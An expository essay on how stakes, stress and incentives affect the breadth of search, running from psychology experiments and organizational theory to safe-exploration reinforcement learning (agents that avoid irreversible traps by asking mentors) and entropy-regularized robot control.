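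A "central" task is the main one, and it can be at the edge of a person's vision. In an experiment described in *Cognitive tunneling* (1983), high school volunteers performed a task at the edge of their visual field, either alone or in front of an audience that was evaluating them. The results partly supported the prediction that stress would not harm performance if the main task was in that position. On this view, stress reduces attention to less important matters rather than narrowing the field of vision.

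Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. *The Role of Epistemic Motivation in the Link between Arousal and Focus* presents eight studies and argues that the hypothesis needs serious qualification. It proposes that arousal does not always narrow attention, but gives people information, such as how urgent a situation is.

The hypothesis is about cues, and an agent can ignore many cues and still consider just as many means. A driver who stops noticing billboards, for example, can still consider the same routes. Narrower attention limits the search only if the ignored cues would have brought another means to mind.

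### The candle problem

The psychologist Karl Duncker devised a puzzle in which a neglected cue matters in this way. People receive a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and have to fix the candle to a wall so that it burns without dripping wax on the table. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle on it. People often miss this because they see the box only as a container, a difficulty Duncker called *functional fixedness*.

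In 1962, Sam Glucksberg used the puzzle to test the effect of prizes. He promised some participants $5 if they were among the fastest quarter and $20 if they were the fastest of all. Participants with a chance of a prize did better than the others when the tacks lay beside the empty box, but significantly worse when the tacks were in the box. Behavioral Scientist's *How Incentives Hinder Innovation* cites this result as evidence that incentives can make people less creative.

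Ramm, Tjøtta and Torsvik (2013), in *Incentives and Creativity in Groups*, could not reproduce it. They gave the harder version to 79 students in Bergen, Norway, and offered about half of them prizes for speed, with 1,000 kroner (about $167 at the time) for the fastest and 200 kroner for each of the next two. Within the 15-minute limit, 72 percent of those competing for prizes solved the puzzle, compared with 77 percent of the others. Those who solved it took an average of 6.5 minutes with prizes and 5.4 minutes without.

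Both differences are in the direction Glucksberg found, but chance could easily explain them. The experiment casts doubt on a large effect, but with about 40 people in each group, it could have missed a moderate one.

Results from other studies of the same idea also disagree. *The Influence of Motivation on Cognitive Mechanisms Involved in Problem Solving* (Wieth, 2005) describes a 1979 experiment by McGraw and McCullers in which participants measured out water using jars of different sizes. One method solved the first nine problems, but the tenth required a new one. Participants with an incentive took much longer to give up the old method than those without one. This result comes closer to measuring search than most in this field, because it shows how long people kept using a method after it stopped working.

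In Wieth's own experiments, an incentive improved performance both on problems solved in a series of steady steps and on problems that require a new way of seeing the situation. This is evidence against the view that incentives make people persist with one approach, because such persistence should improve performance on the first kind of problem and harm it on the second. In further experiments, participants with an incentive spent no more time on the problems but remembered more of them afterwards, which suggests that they thought about them more deeply. Time is therefore an imperfect measure of effort. The experiments do not show whether participants also considered more approaches.

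A second person helped more clearly than a prize did. Ramm and colleagues also gave the candle problem to 25 pairs of students, and every pair solved it, with or without prizes. Two people should do better than one simply because either might see the solution, so the researchers matched up students who had worked alone and counted the better result from each match. These artificial pairs averaged 4.4 minutes, while the real pairs averaged 3.2. The artificial pairs were as fast as the real ones in only three of 1,000 simulated sessions. Partners may have suggested approaches that neither would have found alone, although the researchers did not count the ideas that came up.

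### Choking under pressure

People *choke under pressure* when trying hard to do well makes them do worse. In *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (2005, published in a journal in 2009), Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues tested whether large prizes have this effect. They asked 87 residents of a rural town in India to play six games that drew on creativity, concentration or physical skill. The highest prize in each game was 4, 40 or 400 rupees, depending on the group. The largest was about four-fifths of the average person's monthly spending in rural India.

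Participants offered the largest prizes did worst. They reached the top performance level in 6 percent of games, compared with 26 percent for the smallest prizes and 22 percent for the middle ones. They also earned a smaller share of the money they could have won, 20 percent compared with 35 and 37 percent. The difference in share of possible earnings between the largest-prize group and the other two groups combined was statistically significant in only three of the six games.

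Most of these games involve little search for means. A person throwing a ball at a target, for example, already knows what to do and has to do it well. The game that came closest was a puzzle in which participants had to fit nine quarter circles into a frame. Eight go in easily, but the ninth fits only if the pieces are in a particular arrangement. Within two minutes, 25 percent of participants solved it for the smallest prize, 33 percent for the middle prize and none for the largest. Those offered the largest prize may have tried fewer arrangements, or tried just as many but been clumsier or more distracted. The recorded solution times don't show which explanation is right.

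In a second experiment, 24 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology performed two tasks for up to $30 per task and then for up to $300 per task, or in the reverse order. They had to press two keys alternately as fast as possible and find the two numbers in a set of twelve that add up to 10. Students pressed the keys faster for the larger prizes but found fewer correct pairs. Ariely and colleagues concluded that high pay improves performance when only physical effort matters and can harm it when a task also requires thought. In a third experiment, an audience harmed performance much as large prizes had. Students in Chicago solved an average of 1.16 anagrams out of three when they worked in private and 0.67 when others watched.

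Later results for the number task are weaker. Macera (2025), in *The roles of selection and practice in mitigating negative responses*, repeated it with students in Chile and again compared two levels of pay, one ten times the other. Among 144 students who had little practice and did not know the task when they signed up, the average number of correct answers fell by 6 percent at the higher pay, from 6.2 to 5.8, which chance could explain. Performance rose by 9 percent among students who could practice for up to 20 minutes, and by 12 percent among students who had answered an advertisement for people who were fast at adding.

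Macera's payment scheme makes the small decline harder to interpret. Students earned nothing unless they solved at least ten problems, and only 16 percent of the unpracticed group solved that many at the lower pay. The larger prize hardly raised the stakes for a student who had no hope of reaching ten.

Holst-Hansen and Bergenholtz (2020) avoided this problem in *Does the size of rewards influence performance in cognitively demanding tasks?* by paying for every correct answer. They gave 149 people, mostly students in Denmark, ten minutes of the number task and ten minutes of anagrams, at either 2 or 10 kroner per correct answer. The higher rate had no statistically significant effect on performance or on how hard people said they had tried. But it was only five times the lower rate, and most participants could not earn close to a month's income, so the result is weak evidence about very large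 prizes.

Holst-Hansen and Bergenholtz also reviewed earlier work, which found that tennis, golf and basketball players tend to do worse when more depends on a shot. The laboratory studies of mental tasks they reviewed found positive effects, negative effects and no effect. *Monkeys exhibit a paradoxical decrease in performance in high-stakes scenarios* reports a decline similar to the one in sports. Three monkeys had to reach for a target quickly and accurately, and all three succeeded less often for a rare "jackpot" reward than for a merely large one.

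Choking therefore seems better established for skilled movements than for thought. Relative to monthly spending, the Nairobi students' bonus was at least as large as the largest prize in any of the Indian games. Their reasoning improved little, but it did not worsen sharply.

### Paying only for the best offer

The breadth of a search is easier to measure when options arrive one at a time, as in the *secretary problem*. A person sees a series of candidates or offers in random order and must accept or reject each one immediately, with no chance to go back. In the classical version, the person earns something only by choosing the best one. With a long series, the best rule is to reject about the first 37 percent and then take the next one that is better than all of those.

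An experiment at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand varied how 178 students earned money for this task. The students went through ten series of up to 20 offers. One group earned a flat fee of NZ$9.50, another earned an amount proportional to the offers they accepted, and a third earned NZ$4.60 for each series in which they took the highest offer and nothing for the other series. The researchers chose the rates so that each group would earn roughly the same.

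Students who earned money only for the highest offer looked at more offers before accepting one. They took the highest offer in 2.7 of ten series on average, compared with 2.0 for those on commission and 1.6 for those on the flat fee. Students on commission did not search longer than those on the flat fee, even though the flat fee gave no financial reason to search.

This pattern fits the theory well. In the researchers' simulations, the length of the search had little effect on the average price accepted but a large effect on the chance of taking the highest offer. A good offer paid students on commission almost as much as the best one, so they had little to gain from seeing another. The third group had higher stakes, although total pay was similar, because the second-best offer was worth no more to them than the worst.

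The students could widen this search just by saying no, without having to think of a new option or doubt their way of looking at the problem, as the students in Nairobi had to. The shop experiment was just as simple in this respect, but most people there responded little to higher prices, perhaps because a gradual saving makes the benefit of continuing less obvious than an all-or-nothing reward does.

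### Organizations under threat

Organizations also choose between searching for new means and working harder at familiar ones, and management theorists have made opposite predictions about which they do when things go badly. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton proposed in 1981 that a threat makes an organization restrict the information it uses and concentrate control among fewer people, and that it then relies on familiar responses even when these no longer suit the situation. Their *threat-rigidity* thesis also covers individuals and groups.

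Cyert and March argued in 1963 that an organization starts to look for solutions when its results fall short of a target. They called this *problemistic search*. It resembles Simon's account of satisficing, in which difficulty can lead an agent to consider more alternatives.

The evidence does not clearly favor either theory. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, reviewed more than forty years of work on threat rigidity. They found that the thesis is popular, but that researchers have often departed from its core arguments and done little to develop it. The number of papers that invoke the thesis is therefore a poor guide to how often threats narrow a search. They recommend studying which threats cause rigidity and in what circumstances, and following its effects over time.

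*Organizational responses to performance feedback* (2021) combined the results of 113 studies of how organizations respond to feedback on their performance. The studies often conflict. The analysis attributes much of the conflict to differences in the kind of feedback, the action studied and the surrounding conditions, so the effect of missing a target may vary.

These studies look at whether organizations start or stop particular strategic actions, not at how many they consider. After a bad year, a company might search widely, examining twenty plans, and still keep its old one. It might also adopt the first new plan someone suggests, with almost no search.

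The two theories may describe different situations. A company that narrowly misses its profit target usually still has the time and money to look for alternatives. One that may run out of cash next month has less of both, and a failed experiment could bankrupt it, so keeping to familiar means may be rational. The source of the problem may matter too. Managers can learn from a missed target that their present methods are failing, while an outside threat, such as a new competitor, may leave them convinced that those methods only need more effort.

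Concentrating control could narrow a search even if the people in charge work harder. In the candle experiment, pairs solved the problem faster than the better of two people working separately, and an organization that leaves decisions to a few executives may lose a similar benefit. To test this, researchers would need to record who raised which alternatives before a decision, and compare organizations that had missed a target with those whose survival was in doubt.

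## When trying a new means could be ruinous

A *trap* is a state from which an agent cannot recover, such as bankruptcy for a company short of cash. If trying a new means could lead to a trap, a failed trial may take away everything the agent would have gained afterward. This undermines the usual argument for trying new means, which is that a failed trial wastes a little time, while a successful one benefits the agent for as long as it keeps using what it found.

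Most research on *reinforcement learning*, in which programs learn from rewards by trial and error, ignores traps, which are situations an agent can't recover from. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that much of it assumes *ergodicity*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can undo any mistake. An algorithm built on that assumption may fail catastrophically in the real world, where some mistakes can't be undone.

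### A trial that might end everything

Suppose a familiar means pays 1 a period for N periods. A new means pays 1 + g a period with probability q and ends everything with probability d. Otherwise it wastes one period, after which the agent goes back to the familiar means. The net gain from trying it is

qgN − dN − (1 − q − d).

The first term is the expected benefit of a better means, the second is the expected loss of the familiar income, and the third is the expected loss from a wasted period.

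With N = 100, g = 0.2 and q = 0.3, the first term is 6. If d is 0.01, the trial is worth 6 − 1 − 0.69 = 4.31, so the agent should go ahead. If d is 0.07, it is worth 6 − 7 − 0.63 = −1.63, so the agent should keep its current means. The trial breaks even when d is about 0.054.

Raising every payoff by the same factor never changes the decision, because the agent has more to lose as well as more to gain, as with the accident in Weitzman's problem. Multiplying by ten, for example, turns 4.31 into 43.1 and −1.63 into −16.3. A longer future doesn't always justify the trial either. At d = 0.05, the trial is worthwhile once N exceeds 65. But when d is at least qg, here 0.06, no horizon is long enough, because each extra period adds at least as much to the expected loss as to the expected benefit.

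How well the familiar means works can change the decision. If it yields only 0.5 a period and the new one would still yield 1.2, the trial at d = 0.07 is worth about 17. A patient whose current treatment works well should refuse a dangerous experimental drug that a patient with no other hope should take, though both have their lives at stake.

The risk of ruin also grows with each new means an agent tries. An agent that tries twenty, each with an independent 1 percent chance of ruin, has about an 18 percent chance of ruin overall.

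### A guarantee that requires trying everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter studied agents that must learn to do well in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, with rewards between 0 and 1. Such an agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every one of these environments, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best it could get from its current situation. This standard is lenient, because even an agent in a trap meets it, since no other policy would do better from there.

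Cohen and colleagues proved that even this standard is dangerous. For any event, an asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either make it happen or lose the ability to. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent with ordinary real-world powers, such as a person or an autopilot, can always destroy itself.

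Suppose an agent must do well in every possible environment, but after pressing a button fifty times without benefit, it decides never to press it again. Some possible environment matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives the maximum reward forever after the fifty-first press. The agent would permanently fall short in that environment, so it must press again, and the same argument applies after every later failure. It also applies to any finite plan that a computer could specify and that the agent has endless chances to carry out. Some of those plans could destroy the agent. If each attempt at one has a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing so, the agent survives 1,000 attempts with probability 0.37 and 10,000 attempts with probability below 0.0001.

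The theorem has to assume that the true environment offers no way of earning near-maximal rewards forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption No Heaven. The three leading asymptotically optimal agents explore so thoroughly that they are destroyed or incapacitated even without it. Nearly the same result holds under a weaker standard, which requires the agent to approach the best possible reward only on average over time.

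The theorem doesn't specify when the agent will be destroyed, and this could happen later than any practical lifetime. It also applies only to agents that have the guarantee, which an agent can do without. A *Bayesian* agent, which weighs possible environments by their probability, would think a miraculous fifty-first press very unlikely and might reasonably stop. The compulsion to explore also doesn't come from caring a great deal about the outcome, since it would be the same if every reward, including the maximum, were a thousand times smaller.

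### Assuming the worst

Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing asymptotic optimality with the more modest goal of doing at least as well as a trusted mentor. Their program Mentee explores only by handing control to the mentor, and does so more often when the expected gain in information is larger. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid where each cell had a one-in-five chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee handed over control on 6.7 percent of steps and got more reward than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. Between these explorations, Mentee chooses its own actions, and nothing guarantees that they won't lead it into a trap.

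*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that ranks its possible models of the world by probability and keeps the most likely ones until their combined probability reaches a set threshold β, such as 95 percent. The agent then finds each policy's lowest expected reward under any of these models, and follows the policy for which this worst case is best.

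To decide whether to ask its mentor for help, the agent randomly picks a model of the world and a model of the mentor, in proportion to how probable it thinks each is. It asks for help when, under these models, the mentor would exceed the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also asks whenever every option has a worst-case value of zero.

Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. They also proved that if β, the agent's degree of pessimism, is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. For every model of the world, the agent also considers a second model that makes the same predictions until the event occurs and gives no reward afterward. Because the event has never happened, past experience can't rule out the second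 version of the true model. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep considering that version, it will judge causing the event to be worthless. The designers don't have to describe the catastrophe they fear, as long as the mentor would never cause it.

This protection can require extreme pessimism. The chance of a violation is at most (1 − β) divided by the probability that the agent initially gives to the twin. If that probability is 0.001, guaranteeing that the chance is at most 5 percent requires a β of 0.99995. The proofs assume that the true world is among the agent's models and that real rewards never fall to zero. The calculations are feasible only when the models are very simple.

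A pessimistic agent can do better than copy its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2. The agent takes the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar effect more simply. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is also possible, where L is large. Once it is used to good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. This is the worked example with a small g. If the agent assigns probability p to every future reward being −L, its expected reward is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected reward is −1 or less, so with L = 999 a probability of 1 in 500 is enough. It also hands over control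 at random times, less and less often, to learn from the mentors.

Ebtekar and Cohen proved that this agent comes to match its best mentor at almost all times, and that with a large enough L it never triggers an event before a mentor does. The L required doubles with every extra bit in the shortest program that can recognize the event, so an event whose shortest program is 20 bits longer needs an L about a million times larger. No computer could run this agent exactly.

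### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) explains why an agent in a world with traps needs some outside help or prior knowledge. Suppose the agent faces two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Ignoring either one could mean missing the high rewards, but the agent can't tell which is which without trying them.

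Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in the worst case, an agent must either keep asking a mentor for help indefinitely or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. The agent can avoid both outcomes if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn in a world without catastrophes.

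The 2025 algorithm uses an ordinary learning program to predict what the mentor would do. Before acting on a prediction, the agent looks for an earlier situation in which it asked for help and the mentor took the predicted action. If the nearest such situation is within a set distance of the present one, the agent acts on the prediction. Otherwise, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do, and remembers the answer. It also occasionally asks at random to train the prediction program.

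Plaut and colleagues proved that as the number of steps grows, the agent's average shortfall from the mentor falls toward zero, and so does the rate at which it asks for help. The result holds even if the agent never sees the same situation twice, can't undo its mistakes and never gets a fresh start. The proof relies on *local generalization*, the assumption that what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. The agent must also know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, observe its situation fully and measure distances between situations perfectly. The last requirement means that the agent must always recognize when a situation is unfamiliar, which Plaut and colleagues describe as a major open problem.

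An agent's need for help can decline very slowly. Ignoring constant factors, the bound on the share of steps that require help is T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Over a million steps, the bound is about 3 percent when n is 1 and 53 percent when n is 10.

This agent never observes its rewards, so it asks its mentor for help as often when a mistake would be trivial as when it would be terrible. If each question takes a fixed amount of the mentor's time, the agent's designers should shorten the distance beyond which it asks when the stakes are higher. The agent would then ask more often and rely less on loose resemblances.

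### A hidden catastrophe

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) measures the benefits and drawbacks of caution in a simple game. An agent repeatedly chooses between two arms, like those of slot machines. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent isn't told which is which. In a safe world, nothing else happens. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000.

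A Bayesian agent starts with a probability that the world is risky and maximizes its expected reward. An *infra-Bayesian* agent doesn't assign probabilities to the world being safe or risky. It compares each arm's reward in both kinds of world and chooses the arm with the higher worst-case reward. The table compares this agent with Bayesian agents that always choose the arm with the higher expected reward. *Regret* is how much less reward an agent gets than one that knows everything about the world and follows the best policy.

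| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The results fit a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per pull over about 100 pulls. Each pull of the dangerous arm would then yield 9.6 less on average than a pull of the other arm. The typical cautious agent therefore pulled it about once, while the typical overconfident one pulled it more than sixty times. In a safe world, the worse arm yields 0.4 less per pull, so the infra-Bayesian agent's regret of 39.6 means it chose that arm almost every time.

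A Bayesian agent with accurate expectations did just as well as the infra-Bayesian one in the mostly risky worlds and far better in the mostly safe ones. Assuming the worst therefore protects against badly mistaken expectations. Judging roughly by the medians, an agent that assumes the worst does 600 better than a Bayesian agent that wrongly expects safety, and 39 worse than one that rightly expects it, so assuming the worst is worthwhile if the chance of wrongly expecting safety is above about 6 percent.

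The loss of 1,000 is not strictly a trap, because the agent goes on playing afterward. The experiment also kept all payoffs the same. Multiplying them by ten would not change either agent's choices.

### Why danger makes considering more valuable

The danger of a means is a reason not to try it, but it also increases the value of considering it. In the worked example, suppose a simulation can show whether the new means is fatal, but not whether it is any good. This lets the agent try the means only if it is not fatal. The table gives the net gain over keeping to the familiar means.

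| Chance that the means is fatal (d) | Trying it without the simulation | Simulating first | Value of the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.31 | 5.31 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 5.35 | 5.00 |
| 0.07 | −1.63 | 5.37 | 5.37 |

The last value is 5.37 rather than 7.00 because an agent without the simulation would refuse the trial. The simulation is therefore worth over five times as much for the most dangerous means as for the least dangerous. Its value also grows with the stakes. If it has a fixed cost of 10, it isn't worthwhile at the original stakes at any of these levels of danger, but doubling the payoffs makes it worthwhile at d = 0.07. So higher stakes can lead the agent to consider more means, even when they could never justify trying one without simulating it first.

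An imperfect simulation can still be useful. At d = 0.07, if it missed half of the fatal cases and raised no false alarms, the agent would gain 1.87 by relying on it. If it missed more than about 77 percent, relying on it would be worse than refusing the trial. An agent that trusts a poor simulation too much can therefore end up worse off than one without a simulation.

Advice from someone who already knows the danger works the same way, as does a test that the agent can reverse. Cohen and colleagues list several such methods, including simulators for driving programs and algorithms that take only actions they can probably return from. Cohen and colleagues compare these methods to how parents arrange a child's surroundings so that exploring might break an arm but not a neck.

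Waiting can be worthwhile too, because an agent that keeps to its familiar means can usually try the new one later, but it cannot undo a fatal trial. At d = 0.01, trying the new means now is worth 4.31. If the agent could learn next period whether it is fatal without giving anything up, perhaps from someone else's trial, waiting would be worth 5.25. Each further period of delay lowers that value by only 0.06, so the agent should be willing to wait up to sixteen periods to find out.

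### Caution that never finds out it was needless

A co-author of the *Curiosity* paper wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He didn't think it likely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on flight every day and would never know.

An agent that underestimates a danger will eventually run into it if it keeps taking the risk. An overestimate goes uncorrected, because the agent avoids the trial that would prove it wrong. In the worked example, an agent that believes d is 0.07 will refuse the new means. If d is really zero, the agent gives up an expected 5.3, and it won't learn this even if it uses the familiar means for a lifetime.

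An agent may stop trying a new means even when trying it poses no danger. Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent with one action that always gives a reward of 1/2 and another that gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent starts out thinking there is an even chance that this time will never come. At first, the second action is worth trying because one attempt raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If an attempt at step 100 fails, the agent puts the chance that the action will ever give a reward at 1 in 103, and trying again is no longer worth giving up the certain 1/2. If the second action starts giving rewards at step 200, the agent will get half of what it could have got from then on. Multiplying both rewards by the same number would not lead it to try again.

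A pessimistic agent gives up more opportunities. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may never achieve a benign result that none of its mentors can achieve. More adventurous mentors might help if someone could first establish that they are safe. Cohen and Hutter also cite earlier experiments by Gaskett, in which learning programs that always planned for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

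### Turning down free information

An agent may also decline to consider a means because it doubts that it will act well on what it learns. Good's theorem, that free information never makes a choice worse, applies to agents that maximize expected utility. These include people who are risk-averse in the usual economic sense, meaning that each extra dollar matters less to them than the last. The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a theory that allows another kind of risk aversion, in which an agent gives extra weight to a gamble's worse outcomes.

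Ordinary expected utility theory weights an improvement over the worst outcome by its probability, p. Buchak's theory weights it by r(p), where the function r describes the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p², for example, an even chance of improvement gets a weight of a quarter instead of a half.

Suppose such an agent has a familiar means with a value of 0. A new one has a 0.1 chance of being better by 10 and a 0.9 chance of being worse by 20. A free test always approves the new means if it is good, but wrongly approves one harmful means in ninety. After an approval, the new means has a 0.91 chance of being good. The agent values trying it at −20 + 0.91² × 30, or about 4.8, so it would go ahead.

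Before the test, the agent sees things differently. Taking the test and acting on it gives a 0.01 chance of −20, a 0.89 chance of 0 and a 0.1 chance of 10. The chance of avoiding the worst outcome is 0.99, and the chance of the best is 0.1, so the agent values this plan at

−20 + 0.99² × 20 + 0.1² × 10 ≈ −0.3.

This is less than 0, so the agent turns down the free test. An agent that maximized expected utility would value the same plan at 0.8 and take the test. The risk-averse agent could avoid harm by taking the test and ignoring the result, but it foresees that it would not ignore an approval.

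Buchak accepts that refusing evidence in this way can be rational, while critics consider it a weakness of the theory. Either way, this is an exception to the prediction that higher stakes widen a search. Multiplying the payoffs by ten turns −0.3 into −3, so the agent has even more reason to refuse. It would accept a more reliable test that wrongly approved at most about one harmful means in 360.

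## A simulated robot whose exploration shrinks as rewards grow

In ordinary reinforcement learning, making every reward ten times larger doesn't change which policy is best, because every policy then earns ten times as much on average. But many programs that control robots also receive a bonus for acting unpredictably. For these programs, larger rewards make the best policy concentrate on fewer actions, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts about search.

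### A bonus for unpredictable actions

The *entropy* of a policy measures how widely it spreads its probability over the available actions. If π(a) is the probability of action a, the entropy is

H = −Σ π(a) log π(a),

where the sum runs over all the actions. It is zero when the program always does the same thing and highest when every action is equally likely. *Entropy-regularized* reinforcement learning adds αH to the reward at each step. The weight α is the *temperature*.

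Let Q(a) be the expected long-run value of action a. Moving a little probability from action b to action a gains Q(a) − Q(b) for each unit of probability moved, and changes the entropy by log π(b) − log π(a). If the policy is the best possible, no such move can improve it, so for every pair of actions

Q(a) − Q(b) = α[log π(a) − log π(b)].

The only policy that satisfies this makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(Q(a)/α).

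Suppose two actions are worth 1.0 and 0.9, and α is 0.1. The program should take the better action 73 percent of the time. If both rewards are multiplied by ten, it should take the better action more than 99.99 percent of the time. At the original rewards, the 73–27 split earns 0.027 less reward on average than always taking the better action, but it adds a bonus of 0.058. At the larger rewards, the same split would lose 0.27 for the same bonus.

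Multiplying every reward by k therefore has the same effect as dividing α by k. This also holds for tasks with many steps, where Q includes the expected value of later bonuses, because dividing the whole objective by k leaves the original rewards and a temperature of α/k.

### The Ant experiment

In *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues built a learning program on this rule. One neural network, the critic, estimates Q. Another, the actor, is the policy, and training pushes it toward the exp(Q/α) rule. In this first version, the researchers set the temperature indirectly by scaling the rewards.

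Haarnoja and colleagues varied this multiplier on Ant, a standard task in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk. When rewards were small, the robot acted almost at random and learned little. When they were large, it learned quickly at first, but its policy then became nearly deterministic, and it got stuck with a poor way of moving because it no longer explored enough to find a better one. It did best with rewards in between. The best multiplier differed from task to task, and the researchers found it was the only setting they had to tune.

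The randomness was useful mainly for learning. Once trained, the robot generally got more reward by taking the average of the actions its policy might choose than by picking one at random. On a harder task with a simulated humanoid, the results of a version of the program without the entropy bonus varied widely between training runs.

The Ant searches by trying actions rather than considering them, but a fall in the simulator isn't permanent, because the next attempt starts afresh. Its entropy is also only a rough measure of how widely it searches. The actor picks each movement from a bell curve, and a wider curve may only mean that the robot wobbles more while walking the same way.

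*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) illustrates distinct means better. Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a goal. It always used the same route with ordinary reinforcement learning, but used many with the entropy bonus. When they put an obstacle in the way, the first policy almost always hit it, while the second often got around it. They stress that this protection requires a fairly large α. If the rewards grow and α stays the same, the program loses its alternative routes.

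### Tuning the temperature automatically

Rewards can outgrow a fixed temperature during training even if nobody multiplies them, because a robot that has learned to walk earns more than one that keeps falling over. Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let the program adjust the temperature, α. The designer sets a target for the policy's average entropy, and the program raises α when the entropy is below the target and lowers it when the entropy is above. With this method, a real four-legged robot learned to walk in about two hours.

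Automatic tuning cancels the effect of multiplying all the rewards. In the two-action example, if the rewards become ten times larger, the program raises α from 0.1 to 1, and the split returns to 73–27. The policy may narrow while α is still rising.

However, tuning doesn't remove the effect of differences in stakes within a task, because the program uses the same α everywhere. The more the choice of action matters in a situation, the less randomly the program acts. Haarnoja and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a program should act consistently when it can clearly tell good actions from bad. It is a disadvantage if the program has misjudged the actions in a high-stakes situation, because it will rarely try the alternatives there.

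*Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, 2026) describes soft actor-critic as still among the most widely used programs of its kind. Automatic tuning has become standard. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual entropy target as minus the number of action dimensions, which for a robot may be the number of joints it can move. The target can be negative because entropy can fall below zero when actions vary continuously. If each joint's setting ranges from −1 to 1, a policy that picks evenly from about 18 percent of that range for each joint meets the target.

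Designers adapt the target to their robots. *FastDSAC* (2026) used a target of zero in simulations and when training policies for a real humanoid robot. For an underwater robot that follows pipelines, *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) kept α from falling below 0.018, so the bonus could shrink but not vanish. In each case the designers decide how random the program should be, and the size of the rewards has little influence on its overall randomness.

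In *Mind Your Entropy*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that the usual method aims for the same entropy at every step. Their program instead has an entropy budget for its whole future, which it can use where randomness is most helpful. On a later version of the Ant task, it scored 8,640, compared with 7,086 for the program it was based on. The researchers set a much tighter budget for two tasks in which robots easily fall over.

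Their results also suggest that the bonus helps more on some tasks than on others. On Ant, soft actor-critic scored 6,427 and TD3, a program without an entropy bonus, scored 6,184. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs. On the humanoid task, soft actor-critic scored 9,336 and TD3 scored 5,632. The two programs differ in other ways, so the bonus may not explain the whole gap.

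### What the bonus pays for

Higher stakes affect a different quantity in the Ant experiment than in the rule that an agent should examine a means when kV > c, which is why the two seem to conflict. In the rule, the benefit of searching, kV, grows with the stakes while c stays fixed. Soft actor-critic gives a fixed bonus for a random action, and the reward that the agent gives up by taking that action grows with the stakes.

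But V is the value of what the agent might learn, while the entropy bonus rewards randomness whether or not the program learns anything from it. In the two-action example, the program already has the exact values of both actions and has nothing to learn, yet it takes the worse action 27 percent of the time. The bonus also doesn't favor unfamiliar actions. If two actions have the same estimated value, the program takes them equally often, even if it has tried one thousands of times and the other only once.

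A program that explored to gain information would explore just as much if its rewards were larger, because the gains and losses from a trial grow together, as in the previous section. It would explore more only if each trial also took a fixed amount of some other resource, such as computing time.

The Ant experiment therefore doesn't refute the prediction about rational agents. With large rewards, the robot ended up with a poor way of moving that further exploration might have improved, so it searched too little by the standard of its own rewards. The experiment does show that larger rewards can make a working program search less if its designers have tied exploration to a bonus that doesn't grow with the rewards.

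In *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Eysenbach and Levine (2019) doubt that exploration is a good reason for the bonus. Ordinary reinforcement learning can also produce random policies, and researchers often switch off the randomness when they test the trained program. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) similarly treats soft actor-critic with automatic tuning as mainly a way to solve the task, and adds a separate method to encourage exploration.

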